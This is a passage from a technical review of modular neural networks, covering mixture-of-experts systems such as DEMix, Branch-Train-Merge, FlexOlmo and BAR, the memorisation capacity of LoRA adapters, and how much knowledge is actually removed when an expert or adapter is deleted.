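Materials scientists tried a version of this because many properties have too few measurements to train a network. *Towards overcoming data scarcity in materials science* (Chang, Wang and Ertekin, 2022) reports that the Materials Project, a public database, then listed 144,595 inorganic materials but had piezoelectric data for only 3,402 of them.

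They trained 18 networks separately, each to predict one property from a dataset of more than 10,000 examples. They then discarded the output heads and kept the parts that turn a crystal into features. For a new property, the system adds up the features by weight,

f = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x),

and a new head turns the sum f into a prediction. The weights gᵢ add up to 1 and are the same for every material, so the gate chooses networks for each property and not for each input. Training on the new property adjusts the gate, the head and the last layer of each network. There was no common starting model, so the networks could help each other only through this final sum.

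Chang and colleagues tested the method on 19 properties with between 120 and 8,043 examples each. They compared it with training a network from scratch and with the usual shortcut, starting from a single network trained on formation energies, the largest dataset available. The shortcut did worse than training from scratch on 9 of the 19 properties. The combined networks had the lowest average error on 16. For the band gaps in one set of 7,348 materials, their error was 0.385 eV, compared with 0.462 for the shortcut and 0.503 from scratch. Many of the other improvements are smaller than the variation between runs, and in the journal version of *Towards overcoming data scarcity in materials science* the count is 14, not 16. On the smallest dataset, the combined networks had almost four times the error of training from scratch, though results there varied enormously.

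Most of the 18 networks may be unnecessary for predicting any one property. In tests on three properties, a gate limited to two networks did about as well as one that used all 18. Chang and colleagues did not compare their system with a single network trained jointly on all 18 datasets, so it is unknown how much of the benefit of joint training their system keeps.

Later work in chemistry and materials has applied the same idea to other small datasets. *Exploring structure–property relationships in sparse data environments using mixture-of-experts models* (Cheenady, Mukherjee and colleagues) combines pre-trained models to predict the elastic constants of metal-halide perovskites, a family of crystals. *TAME* (Schiller, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) combines physicochemical descriptors, graph networks and language models to predict molecular properties. TAME's experts differ in how they represent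 a molecule, so the result provides little evidence about joining scientific domains. The best tests of joining domains come from language models.

### Experts for kinds of text

DEMix is the earliest of these language models, and its experts are only partly separate. GRAM's designers criticised it for lacking a shared core. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) gave each of eight kinds of text its own feed-forward blocks, but they trained all eight sets at the same time around shared attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other.

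Gururangan and colleagues also ran an early removal test. They switched off one expert at a time, used the remaining experts on its domain, and compared the results with those of a model that had never trained on that domain. The scores are perplexities. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Text | Expert on | Expert off | Never trained on this text |
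|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| US court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

Measured by the loss that training minimises (the logarithm of perplexity), switching off the medical expert undid about 70% of the gain from training on medical papers, and switching off the legal expert undid about 90% of the gain from court opinions. The rest is presumably stored in the shared attention layers and word embeddings, which were trained on all the domains. Gururangan and colleagues therefore say that removing an expert doesn't guarantee forgetting. They did not run a relearning test.

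Separating experts by domain helped on some domains and hurt on others. At the largest size, with the matching expert switched on, DEMix had a perplexity of 12.2 on computer science papers, compared with 13.5 for an ordinary dense model. On news articles it did worse than the dense model, at 13.3 compared with 12.5. News overlaps with the other kinds of text, so it benefits more from sharing. When several experts could contribute to each text, DEMix's average perplexity improved to 13.4, the same as that of a dense model given a label naming the domain.

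Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, trained complete language models separately. In their main experiments, they spent half of the training on a common seed model, copied it eight times, and trained each copy to be an expert in one domain. They then mix the experts' outputs, weighting each expert by how well it has predicted the text so far. Suppose a medical and a legal expert start with equal weight. If they give the opening of a text probabilities of 0.008 and 0.002, their weights become 0.8 and 0.2. If they then give the next word probabilities of 0.3 and 0.05, the mixture gives it 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25.

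With the same number of training updates, the largest mixture had a perplexity of 14.6 over 16 domains, compared with 15.6 for DEMix and 16.3 for a dense model. However, the mixture had 10.4 billion weights and the dense model had 1.3 billion. The extra weights can't fully explain the improvement, because experts trained on random splits of the data did not do well. Averaging the experts into a single network also beat the dense model at every size, but this result depended on the seed phase.

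### Joining experts with a router

Branch-Train-MiX (BTX) joins separately trained models into one mixture of experts. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) started from Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, and trained one copy each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They put the feed-forward blocks of the three copies and the original side by side, averaged all the other weights, and trained the whole model on the combined data for another 80 billion tokens. This last stage trains the router to choose between experts, but it requires all the data in one place. It also lets data from any domain change any expert, so nobody can be sure afterwards that the code expert contains only what it learned from the code data.

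FlexOlmo removes that joint stage. It is designed for owners who can't share their data, such as hospitals, though none of the seven stand-in datasets in the tests contains medical records. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, proceed as follows:

1. They train a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of public web text.
2. Each owner builds a small mixture with two experts, both copied from the public model's feed-forward blocks. One copy and all the attention layers stay frozen. The owner trains the other copy on 50 billion tokens of private data.
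3. The owner also trains a short list of numbers, rᵢ, that the router will use to recognise the expert's material. It starts as the average embedding (a numerical summary) of some of the owner's documents.
4. To join the experts, the developer stacks these lists into one router. Expert i gets the score rᵢ·x + bᵢ for a token x, where bᵢ is a small handicap, and the experts with the highest scores run.

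The experts are compatible because each one is trained alongside the same frozen copy of the public expert. This indirectly teaches each expert to work with others it was not trained with. Without this step, the average score in a test with four experts fell from 46.7 to 38.8. An optional final step tunes the router on public documents that resemble the private ones.

Shi and colleagues compared FlexOlmo with a jointly trained mixture of experts. Joint training took about twice as much computation for the same data, so they report one version that used the same computation as FlexOlmo and half the data, and another that used twice the computation and all the data. Scores are out of 100.

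| Model | Average of all tests | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| The domain's own expert | – | 50.4 | 22.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint training, equal computation | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint training, double computation | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

FlexOlmo has a better average score than the joint model trained with equal computation, but the margin may not mean much with only 100 questions per test. The results are less favourable for an owner who cares about one domain. FlexOlmo retains 0.1 of the gain over the specialist made by the joint model that saw all the data in mathematics, and −1.1 of it in code, where FlexOlmo scores five points below its own code expert. The joint model trained with equal computation did not beat the specialist in either domain, so there was no gain to retain.

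To update a domain, its owner retrains only that domain's expert and router entry, using 50 billion tokens. The developer may also tune the router again on about 5 billion tokens, but nobody else has to do anything. Shi and colleagues added four experts to an existing set of four.

### Separate post-training

FlexOlmo's recipe fails in the later stages of training, when a language model learns to follow instructions, use tools and reason at length. BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route) extends the recipe to those stages. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) started from a finished chat model and trained four experts, each beside a frozen copy of that model. The experts for mathematics and code went through mid-training (further pre-training on a large domain corpus), supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable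 answers. The experts for tool use and safety (refusing harmful requests) went through only supervised fine-tuning.

BAR keeps all the shared layers frozen in mid-training, then unfreezes more of them at each later stage. Fine-tuning unfreezes the word embeddings and the output layer, because otherwise the tool-use expert can't learn the new tokens it needs and scores 20.3 instead of 46.4. Reinforcement learning unfreezes all the shared layers. Ai2's *Train separately, merge together*, a summary by the institute behind both systems, reports that the reward did not rise at all when these layers stayed frozen. The developers then average the shared layers of the four experts and train only the router, on 5% of the fine-tuning data.

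The combined model scored 49.1 over seven categories of test. Retraining one model on all the domains gave 47.8 without mid-training and 50.5 with it. Morrison and colleagues did not match these models on computation, and BAR runs five experts for every token where the retrained baseline is a dense network. Running only two experts cut its score to 38.8. The four domains differ a good deal:

| Domain | Expert alone | BAR | Retrained jointly, with mid-training |
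|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.8 | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| Code | 50.4 | 49.9 | 59.6 |
| Tool use | 46.4 | 45.6 | 45.9 |
| Safety | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.4 |

Separate training avoids interference with safety. Morrison and colleagues argue that, in a single pipeline, reinforcement learning on mathematics and code erodes the refusals that the model learned earlier. On code, however, the jointly trained model scores more than nine points above the code expert, and BAR shows none of that gain. Data from the other domains may have helped the jointly trained model, but the two pipelines also differ in other ways, so transfer may not explain the whole gap.

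BAR's clearest advantage is that a developer can update one expert by training only that expert and the router. Replacing an old code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9 and changed no other category's score by more than two points. If each domain takes one unit of compute and a developer adds domains one at a time, retraining from scratch at each addition takes 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 units for n domains, while BAR takes about n. For ten domains, that is 55 units against about 10. This advantage disappears when the developer wants a better common model, because every expert then has to be trained again.

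### What experts can't learn from each other

Once the copies separate, training on one domain does not affect another domain's expert, so there can be no interference or transfer between experts during this phase. Anything the domains share must come from the starting model or from how the experts are joined.

Starting a new expert from existing ones can recover some transfer. When Li and colleagues add a domain, they start its expert from an average of the existing experts, weighted by how well each one predicts the new text. *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024) applies the same approach to languages and reports further gains from branching in several rounds along language families. But an expert that starts from another also keeps much of what that expert learned. If a virology expert branches from a general biology expert, deleting the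 biology expert leaves much of the biology in the virology expert. Li and colleagues' guarantee that a removed expert's data will never influence later predictions can therefore hold only if no other expert branched from it.

Joined experts can also do better together than any of them does alone. On a set of college admission tests, FlexOlmo scored 45.8, while the public model and its three private experts scored between 29.0 and 40.7. The router can use different experts in different layers, so the model can combine arithmetic and general knowledge to answer a single question. But joining only combines skills the experts already have. It doesn't improve an expert's own features using patterns from another domain's data, which seems to have happened with molecular crystals in UMA.

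Averaging is the riskiest way to join experts, because their weights may have moved too far apart. If expert i has weights θ₀ + Δᵢ, where θ₀ is the common starting point and Δᵢ is the change from training, the average of four experts is θ₀ plus a quarter of each Δᵢ. This can work reasonably well when the changes are small. When Morrison and colleagues averaged complete models after mid-training, the result was practically useless, scoring 6.5, compared with 36.9 without mid-training. BAR averages only the shared layers, which it keeps frozen for as long as possible.

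### What stays after a withdrawal

As with a LoRA adapter, deleting an expert removes only its own changes, Δᵢ. The shared starting weights, θ₀, remain in the public model and in every other expert. Li and colleagues found that dropping a domain's expert could make their system forget that domain only if the seed model had not trained on it.

The shared public model can write news fairly well without training on news articles. Shi and colleagues filtered these articles out of the public training text, and the public model still scored 76.0 at writing news, compared with 77.7 for the news expert and 80.7 for the full FlexOlmo. When they removed the news expert from FlexOlmo, the news score fell and the other scores hardly changed. But a publisher that withdraws its articles this way should expect the remaining model to write news about as well as the public model does.

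Removing an expert may not remove its skill, because other experts may have learned it too. FlexOlmo's mathematics expert scores 15.8 on code, the code expert 21.0 and the full system 17.2, so withdrawing the code expert might reduce the system's ability to program only slightly. FlexOlmo guarantees that removing an expert also removes the weights trained on its owner's documents, but the guarantee does not cover what the remaining model can do. Copyright holders and hospitals need this guarantee because trained weights can leak text. Given the first 32 tokens of documents from the mathematics data, the mathematics expert reproduced 1.6% of them almost exactly and FlexOlmo 0.7%, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen the data.

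Removing an expert from BAR takes more work because the shared layers average every expert's changes. A developer who has kept the separate versions can average them again without the removed one and retrain the router. Morrison and colleagues in effect tested this when they built BAR up one expert at a time. Adding the tool-use expert raised the model's tool-use score from 19.9 to 45.8. On safety, the model already scored 74.9 before they added the safety expert, compared with 51.3 for the original chat model, so training the other experts had supplied about half of the eventual gain.

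An owner who uses an expert alone still gets a model with some general knowledge. After the BTX code expert trained on 210 billion tokens of code and related data, its score on a general trivia test fell by about half, from 58.5% to 29.9%. A FlexOlmo expert also needs the public model's attention layers to run.

All these systems need domain labels, which EMO does not. Even with perfect labels, removing an expert might not remove all of the system's knowledge of that domain, because the common model that the experts start from may have learned some of it too. In FlexOlmo, the common model trained on a trillion tokens of web text, twenty times as many tokens as any single expert, so a hospital that withdrew its expert would leave behind whatever medicine the common model had learned. Developers could keep a sensitive domain out of the common model, but that model is also the main source of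 transfer between experts.

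## Does an adapter hold domain knowledge or draw on the backbone's?

An adapter can improve a model's performance on chemistry questions in two ways. Under the storage hypothesis, the adapter's weights contain the chemical knowledge. Under the elicitation hypothesis, the backbone already contains it, and the adapter only helps the model use it. A higher test score can't show which hypothesis is correct, because a model that lacks the knowledge and a model that has it but answers in the wrong format could both score 40% before training and 70% afterwards.

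If an adapter stores domain knowledge, it should be able to supply facts that were absent from the backbone's training data, and storing more facts should require more adapter weights. If it draws on the backbone's knowledge, very few weights should be enough, and its success should depend heavily on the backbone's training data. An adapter can also do both, for example by storing the names of new drugs while relying on the backbone for the pharmacology.

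### How much an adapter can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), trained language models on synthetic facts and estimated that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. A rank-16 adapter on a 4096 by 4096 matrix has 131,072 weights, so at this rate it could hold

131,072 × 2 = 262,144 bits,

or about 33 kilobytes.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured the capacity of adapters directly. They trained adapters to memorise sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a list of 2,048. A random choice among 2,048 tokens carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704 bits, and nothing the backbone learned earlier can help to predict it. The number of bits memorised from a sequence x is

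m(x) = max(0, 704 − ℓ(x)),

where ℓ(x) is the number of bits needed to encode the sequence using the model's predictions. If a trained model needs only 104 bits for a sequence, it has memorised 600. Tan and colleagues raised the number of sequences until the total stopped growing. These are their results for a small language model of 2.2 million weights:

| Weights trained | Number | Bits stored per weight |
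|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on feed-forward layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |

At these rates, an adapter with 131,072 weights would hold between 33 and 56 kilobytes. To memorise a text, the adapter only has to store what the backbone can't predict. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* gives about 1 bit per token as a typical loss for a language model on its training data. At that loss, the lower figure of 33 kilobytes (262,144 bits) would be enough to memorise about 260,000 tokens, or roughly two novels.

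Most adapters modify many matrices and can hold far more information. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a model with 7 billion weights could hold at least 10 megabytes. Ordinary adapters therefore have room for much domain knowledge, but whether they use that room depends on what they learn and how.

### Teaching new facts

Adapters can store facts that the backbone doesn't seem to know. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights, on facts from a public database and selected those it never got right with any of several prompts. They taught the model up to 3,000 of these facts through a rank-1 adapter on its feed-forward layers. Afterwards it recalled all the facts in a set of 500 and 98% of those in a set of 3,000.

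When Pletenev and colleagues mixed in ten familiar facts for every new one, recall of the 3,000 new facts fell to 48%. They attribute the drop to slower learning, since all the models made the same ten passes through their data. A lack of capacity can't explain it, because a rank-1 adapter on all the layers of this model has about 3 million weights, and even one half that size could store about 1,000 bits per fact, far more than a name or a date needs.

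After training on the new facts, the model got worse at more questions than it improved on in almost every training mixture. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell as the number of new facts grew. It also became less likely to refuse to answer, and when many of the training facts shared an answer, it tended to give that answer to other questions.

Some of the improvements were on facts that the adapter had not been trained on. The adapter may have drawn these from the backbone, since a model can hold an answer even if it never gives it. But the model may also have got some of them right by chance, by repeating common answers. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the adapter draws on the backbone's knowledge, though it is good evidence that the adapter stores facts itself.

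The second prediction of the storage hypothesis, that more facts need more weights, also holds for exact recall. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, trained adapters to memorise a phone book, which no backbone could have learned beforehand. With standard training, Llama 3.1 recalled 0.5% of the numbers exactly at rank 1, 28% at rank 8 and 59% at rank 64. Qwen3, another model with 8 billion weights, recalled 2%, 56% and 100%. In these and other memorisation tasks, the fall in loss closely followed the formula

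ΔL = C·r^α·ℓ^(−β) + b,

where r is the rank, ℓ is the length of the text to memorise, and C, α and β are positive. A higher rank therefore lowers the loss more, and a longer text lowers it less.

The training method also limited recall. Xu and colleagues tried one that concentrates on the tokens the model has not yet memorised, and at rank 64 it raised Llama's recall from 59% to 100%. The adapter therefore had room for the whole phone book, but standard training had used only part of it.

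What an adapter stores also depends on whether it learns from example answers or from rewards. Tan and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter on a small language model by both methods, with secret codes hidden in the training data. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of that in the eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning stored none, because it rewards only correct answers that the model produces itself, and the model almost never produced a code by chance.

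Reinforcement learning stored some information when the model could already do the task. On three-digit addition, training on example answers and training on rewards both raised accuracy from 77% to about 94%. The adapters trained on example answers stored about 193 bits specific to their 2,000 training examples, and those trained on rewards stored about 57. An adapter trained by reinforcement learning is therefore unlikely to hold facts that its backbone could not have produced, so it is the best kind of adapter for studying how the backbone's knowledge is elicited.

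### Improvements from a few bytes

The idea that later training mostly brings out existing knowledge became prominent in 2023 with LIMA, a language model fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Its developers' "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pre-training, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

A later paper, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), made the hypothesis measurable by using the length of the shortest program that brings a model to a given level of performance. For mathematics, translation and following instructions, a program of a few kilobytes could be enough to adapt a pre-trained model. Pre-training made strong performance possible, but reaching it often took a program of megabytes or even gigabytes, which post-training reduced to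 less than a kilobyte.

Experiments with very small updates to a model's weights give similar results. They often report how much of the improvement from full fine-tuning a small update recovers:

share recovered = (score with small update − original score) / (score with full fine-tuning − original score).

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to 50% of the improvement, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

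Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with a method they call TinyLoRA. LoRA can't be made this small, because even at rank 1 its size depends on the width of the network. TinyLoRA replaces a weight matrix W by

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

The matrices U, Σ and V are computed from W and represent its strongest directions. Each Pᵢ is a fixed random matrix, so training sets only the numbers vᵢ, which many layers can share. The adapter can do little more than recombine directions that W already contains.

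Training 13 such numbers by reinforcement learning raised the score of a Qwen2.5 model with about 7.6 billion weights from 76% to 91% on a set of school mathematics problems. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers contain 208 bits, less than a third as many as one of Tan and colleagues' random sequences. That is too few to hold a method for solving mathematics problems, so nearly all of the ability must come from the backbone.

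The result was weaker on harder problems. Averaged over six tests, the same model scored 40.3 before training, 50.1 with 13 trained weights, 53.2 with 196 and 55.2 with full fine-tuning, so 13 weights recovered 66% of the gain from full fine-tuning and 196 recovered 87%. Supervised fine-tuning did much worse with so few weights, reaching only 83% on the school problems with 13 and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that example answers contain a lot of irrelevant detail, which takes up room in the adapter.

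Success also depended on the backbone, as the elicitation hypothesis predicts. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained weights as Llama models to do equally well, possibly because Qwen's pre-training data included similar problems. Larger models also needed fewer trained weights than smaller ones. Morris and colleagues think the backbone may already hold the knowledge and the adapter may change only the style of its output, for example by making it write longer solutions.

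An adapter can also be trained on very little data. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a rank-32 adapter trained on 100 problems matched the accuracy of models that had gone through full reinforcement learning.

These experiments mostly use mathematics, which the models could already do fairly well. Morris and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to fields such as science. Solving a word problem takes a general skill that a model can practise on any similar problem. Answering a virology question also takes knowledge of separate facts, of which there are thousands, and a 208-bit adapter can't supply the ones the backbone lacks.

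### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning is another way to test the hypotheses. An adapter that stores knowledge should do worse than full fine-tuning on large datasets because its capacity is limited, while one that only elicits the backbone's knowledge should rarely reach that limit.

Two well-known comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning seem to disagree. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained language models on programming and mathematics and found that LoRA at the usual low ranks learned less than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if the adapter was large enough and covered the right layers.

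Much of this difference is due to the size of the data. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* covers two kinds of training, one with about 100,000 prompt-response pairs and the other with about 20 billion tokens. At 1 bit per token, memorising 20 billion tokens would take up to 20 billion bits. A rank-256 adapter on all layers of Llama 3.1 has 700 million weights, which at 2 bits each could hold only 1.4 billion bits. This calculation overstates the capacity needed, because a model can learn from text without memorising it, but with a fourteenfold gap it is unsurprising that the adapter falls short.

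For the 100,000 pairs, limited capacity is a weaker explanation. If each pair had 500 tokens, memorising them would take about 50 million bits, and the rank-16 adapter, with 40 million weights, could hold about 80 million bits. An adapter of lower rank could still be too small.

Rank determines when an adapter starts to fall behind full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab tested ranks from 1 to 512. Adapters of all ranks followed nearly the same learning curve as full fine-tuning at first, but lower-rank adapters fell behind sooner. They kept learning after that point, but more slowly.

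Which layers have adapters also matters. An attention-only adapter with 250 million weights did worse than a feed-forward adapter with 240 million, and adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones didn't help. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that feed-forward adapters store about 1.5 times as much per weight as attention adapters. However, Thinking Machines Lab saw the same disadvantage on small datasets, where storage should not have been the limit.

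The last factor is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a comparison that uses the same rate for both can make LoRA look worse than it is. Large batches can also put LoRA at a disadvantage, and raising the rank doesn't fix this.

Data size and rank probably explain more of the disagreement between these two papers than layers and learning rates do. Biderman and colleagues had already found a similar tenfold ratio between the best learning rates and had seen no extra benefit from attention adapters. The papers also measured success differently. Biderman and colleagues tested the answers their models generated, while Thinking Machines Lab measured loss in its supervised experiments.

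With reinforcement learning, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to how little information the rewards provide. In one experiment, the model attempted 10,000 problems 32 times each. If each attempt provides one bit, for right or wrong, training can teach the model at most 320,000 bits about what earns a reward. The rank-1 adapter had 3 million weights, more than enough to store that information.

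Each hypothesis therefore holds under different conditions. Reinforcement learning and training on small datasets need little adapter capacity, as expected if the adapter elicits knowledge already in the backbone. Adapters trained on billions of tokens of new text seem to run out of capacity, which would be hard to explain if they only elicited existing knowledge.

Full fine-tuning also usually makes a model forget more of what it knew before than an adapter does. After training on 20 billion tokens of programming data, Biderman and colleagues' model scored 0.545 on tests of earlier abilities with full fine-tuning and 0.617 with a rank-256 adapter. In mathematics the scores were nearly equal, at 0.559 and 0.567 after 16 passes through the instruction data. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that models trained with LoRA forget less even when both methods learn the new task equally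 well, but that they can forget more at large learning rates.

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that plain LoRA still causes substantial forgetting, and that penalizing certain weight changes reduced it by about 4 percentage points. This forgetting is reversible, however, because subtracting the adapter restores the backbone.

### Adapters on scientific models

For a scientific model, the most informative experiment compares an adapter with three alternatives:

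- Training only a new output head on the backbone's frozen features. If this does as well as the adapter, the features already contained what the task needs.
- Fine-tuning the whole network. If this does much better than the adapter, the task probably needs changes too large for the adapter to hold.
- Training the same network from scratch. If this does as well as the adapter, the backbone's earlier training contributed little.

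Researchers have made parts of this comparison with protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences. In 2024, Schmirler, Heinzinger and Rost fine-tuned three of these models on eight prediction tasks. Fine-tuning almost always did better than training a predictor on frozen features, and LoRA could achieve similar gains to full fine-tuning. The frozen features therefore lacked something useful for these tasks, which LoRA's small change to the backbone could supply.

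Sledzieski and colleagues found in the same year that even this small change can be unnecessary. When they predicted which proteins interact, training only the final classifier was competitive with full fine-tuning, as was LoRA. The backbone had apparently learned most of what the classifier needed for that task from sequences alone.

Bodnar and colleagues (2025) used LoRA for a narrower purpose in Aurora, their Earth-system model. They first adapted the whole network to a new task, such as forecasting air pollution, then added LoRA to the attention layers to improve long forecasts, in which the model repeatedly uses its own predictions as input. Deleting these adapters would probably make long forecasts worse but leave most of the model's knowledge of air pollution in the backbone.

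In chemistry, bigger adapters do not reliably help. *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks* (2026) compares adapters of rank 8, 16 and 32 on language models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion weights. Going from rank 8 to 16 improved both models at planning how to synthesise a molecule, finding links between chemicals and diseases in text, and generating structures from descriptions, but predictions of catalytic activity got worse. Going from 16 to 32 improved those predictions in both models, but only the smaller model improved at planning synthesis, and neither model improved at the other two tasks.

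If these adapters lacked the capacity to store chemical knowledge, each increase in rank should have improved performance on most tasks. The mixed results suggest that capacity was not the main limit above rank 16. They don't show that the knowledge came from the backbone, since rank 16 may have been enough to store what the adapters learned from these datasets.

In Chorna and colleagues' lithium thiophosphate experiment with atomistic models, a new head on the frozen backbone predicted forces less accurately than either fine-tuning the whole network or training from scratch. The experiment didn't test an adapter. Adding LoRA at several ranks would show how small a change to the backbone closes the gap. SPEAR, an equation-solving model, uses low-rank adapters as its experts, but they are trained with the rest of the network instead of being added to a pretrained one, so it can't show what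 the backbone had already learned without them.

### The same adapter on two backbones

The decisive experiment would use two backbones of the same size and design, only one of them trained on the domain's data. A researcher would train identical adapters on both with the same examples, then repeat this with more examples and higher ranks. If adapters only elicit knowledge, a tiny adapter should do well on the backbone trained on the domain's data and fail on the other. If adapters store the knowledge themselves, results should be similar on both backbones and improve with rank and data.

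Tan and colleagues tested this with arbitrary information. They trained the same rank-16 adapter to memorise random sequences on a backbone trained on Wikipedia text and on one with random, untrained weights. At first the adapter stored 2.80 bits per weight on the trained backbone and 0.71 on the random one. The gap arose because the random network's outputs were so small that it could never give any token a probability above about 2%. When the team added a single trainable number that scaled up the outputs, the adapter stored 2.96 bits per weight on the trained backbone and 3.23 on the random one. An adapter therefore doesn't need the backbone's earlier training to store arbitrary information.

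Adapters appear to depend heavily on the backbone for useful skills. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023) compares adapters on a trained RoBERTa, a language model, with adapters on a randomly initialised copy. With adapters of the same rank, the trained backbone did far better on standard language tests. Raising the rank hardly helped the random one, whose score on one test rose only from 0.523 to 0.544. Backbone size also mattered more than adapter size. A larger RoBERTa with a rank-2 adapter beat a smaller one with a rank-6 adapter on seven of eight tests.

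Tan and colleagues cite a contrary result from Hazan and colleagues (2026), in which LoRA on frozen random networks recovered most of the accuracy of full training. Differences in task and rank may explain the disagreement. A random backbone is also a crude control, because it lacks everything a model learns in pretraining. If an adapter on a random backbone fails at a chemistry task, the cause could be that the backbone lacks chemistry knowledge or that it lacks general language ability.

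Evidence from backbones that lack only one domain supports the view that adapters hold domain knowledge. Roland and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on a backbone that had never seen dual-use data, and the results came close to those of models trained with that data. The backbone had still learned language and general science, so the adapters needed to add only the specialised knowledge.

A further difficulty is to tell from a single training run how much a model has learned and how much it has merely brought out. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure for this:

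excess description length = Σ ℓᵢ − n·L,

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose a model trains on 100 examples, its first-sight losses add up to 150 bits, and its final loss on new examples is 0.5 bits each. It has then absorbed 150 − 50 = 100 bits of information that helps with examples it hasn't seen.

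Unlike Tan and colleagues' measure, this one ignores pure memorisation. An adapter that memorises random labels can hold many bits, but its excess description length is about zero, since the labels don't help with new examples. The measure should also be small for elicitation, where the adapter draws on abilities the model already has, because a few examples can be enough to indicate which ability to use. For instance, a model could respond to "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" or with "a simple addition problem", and one example is enough to show which kind of response is wanted.

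*Bits That Count* applies this measure to models of several families and sizes. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to do equally well at something new, and controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. This evidence comes closest to the decisive experiment, because prior knowledge is what separates the two backbones.

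To run the experiment on an atomistic model, researchers would need to carefully choose the backbone that is supposed to lack the domain. Chorna and colleagues found that a model trained on crystals already had most of the features of a model trained on organic molecules. An adapter for organic chemistry might therefore need very few weights on either backbone, even though only one was trained on organic molecules.

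### What deletion removes

Deleting an adapter removes any knowledge stored only in it. The clearest case is the eight-digit codes in Tan and colleagues' experiment. Nothing in the backbone could help reconstruct them, so after deletion an attacker would have to find the original data or guess among 100 million possibilities. A hospital that keeps its patient records out of the backbone and trains only an adapter on them can delete the adapter and be fairly confident that the model no longer contains the records.

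If an adapter only elicits knowledge, a developer who deletes it to remove a dangerous capability leaves that capability in the backbone. The model may score much lower on a test, but someone could restore the score with a new adapter of a few dozen bytes, trained on perhaps only 100 example problems. In some cases, a better prompt could be enough.

Most domain adapters probably hold some domain knowledge and also draw on the backbone's. Deleting a virology adapter trained on recent papers would remove many of those papers' specific findings but leave the general biology in the backbone. The model would be worse at virology, though perhaps still capable enough to be a concern.

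A developer could estimate how much of a domain's capability was in a deleted adapter and how much is in the backbone by training replacement adapters of increasing size on that domain and testing them on facts and problems outside their training data. If a dozen or a hundred weights restore most of the performance, the backbone must hold most of the capability. If a tiny adapter fails to restore it, the backbone may still hold the capability and the developer may only have used the wrong training method. Supervised fine-tuning got much less out of 13 weights than reinforcement learning did. The number of weights needed also depends on the model, since Llama models needed about ten times as many trained weights as Qwen models to reach the same accuracy.

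## Do separate parts of a network do separate jobs?

A network is structurally modular if its parts are separate in the wiring or the weights, and functionally modular if its parts do distinct jobs. A mixture of experts is structurally modular by design, but whether it is functionally modular depends on what the experts learn.

Take two networks that perform the same two tasks. Each has two experts with no weights in common. The table shows how many points of accuracy each task loses when an operator deletes one expert:

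| Network | Expert deleted | Task 1 loses | Task 2 loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | A | 10 | 10 |
| Mixed | B | 10 | 10 |
| Divided | A | 20 | 0 |
| Divided | B | 0 | 20 |

Both networks have equally modular wiring, but only the divided network is functionally modular. In the mixed network, an operator can't remove the ability to do task 1 without damaging the ability to do task 2.

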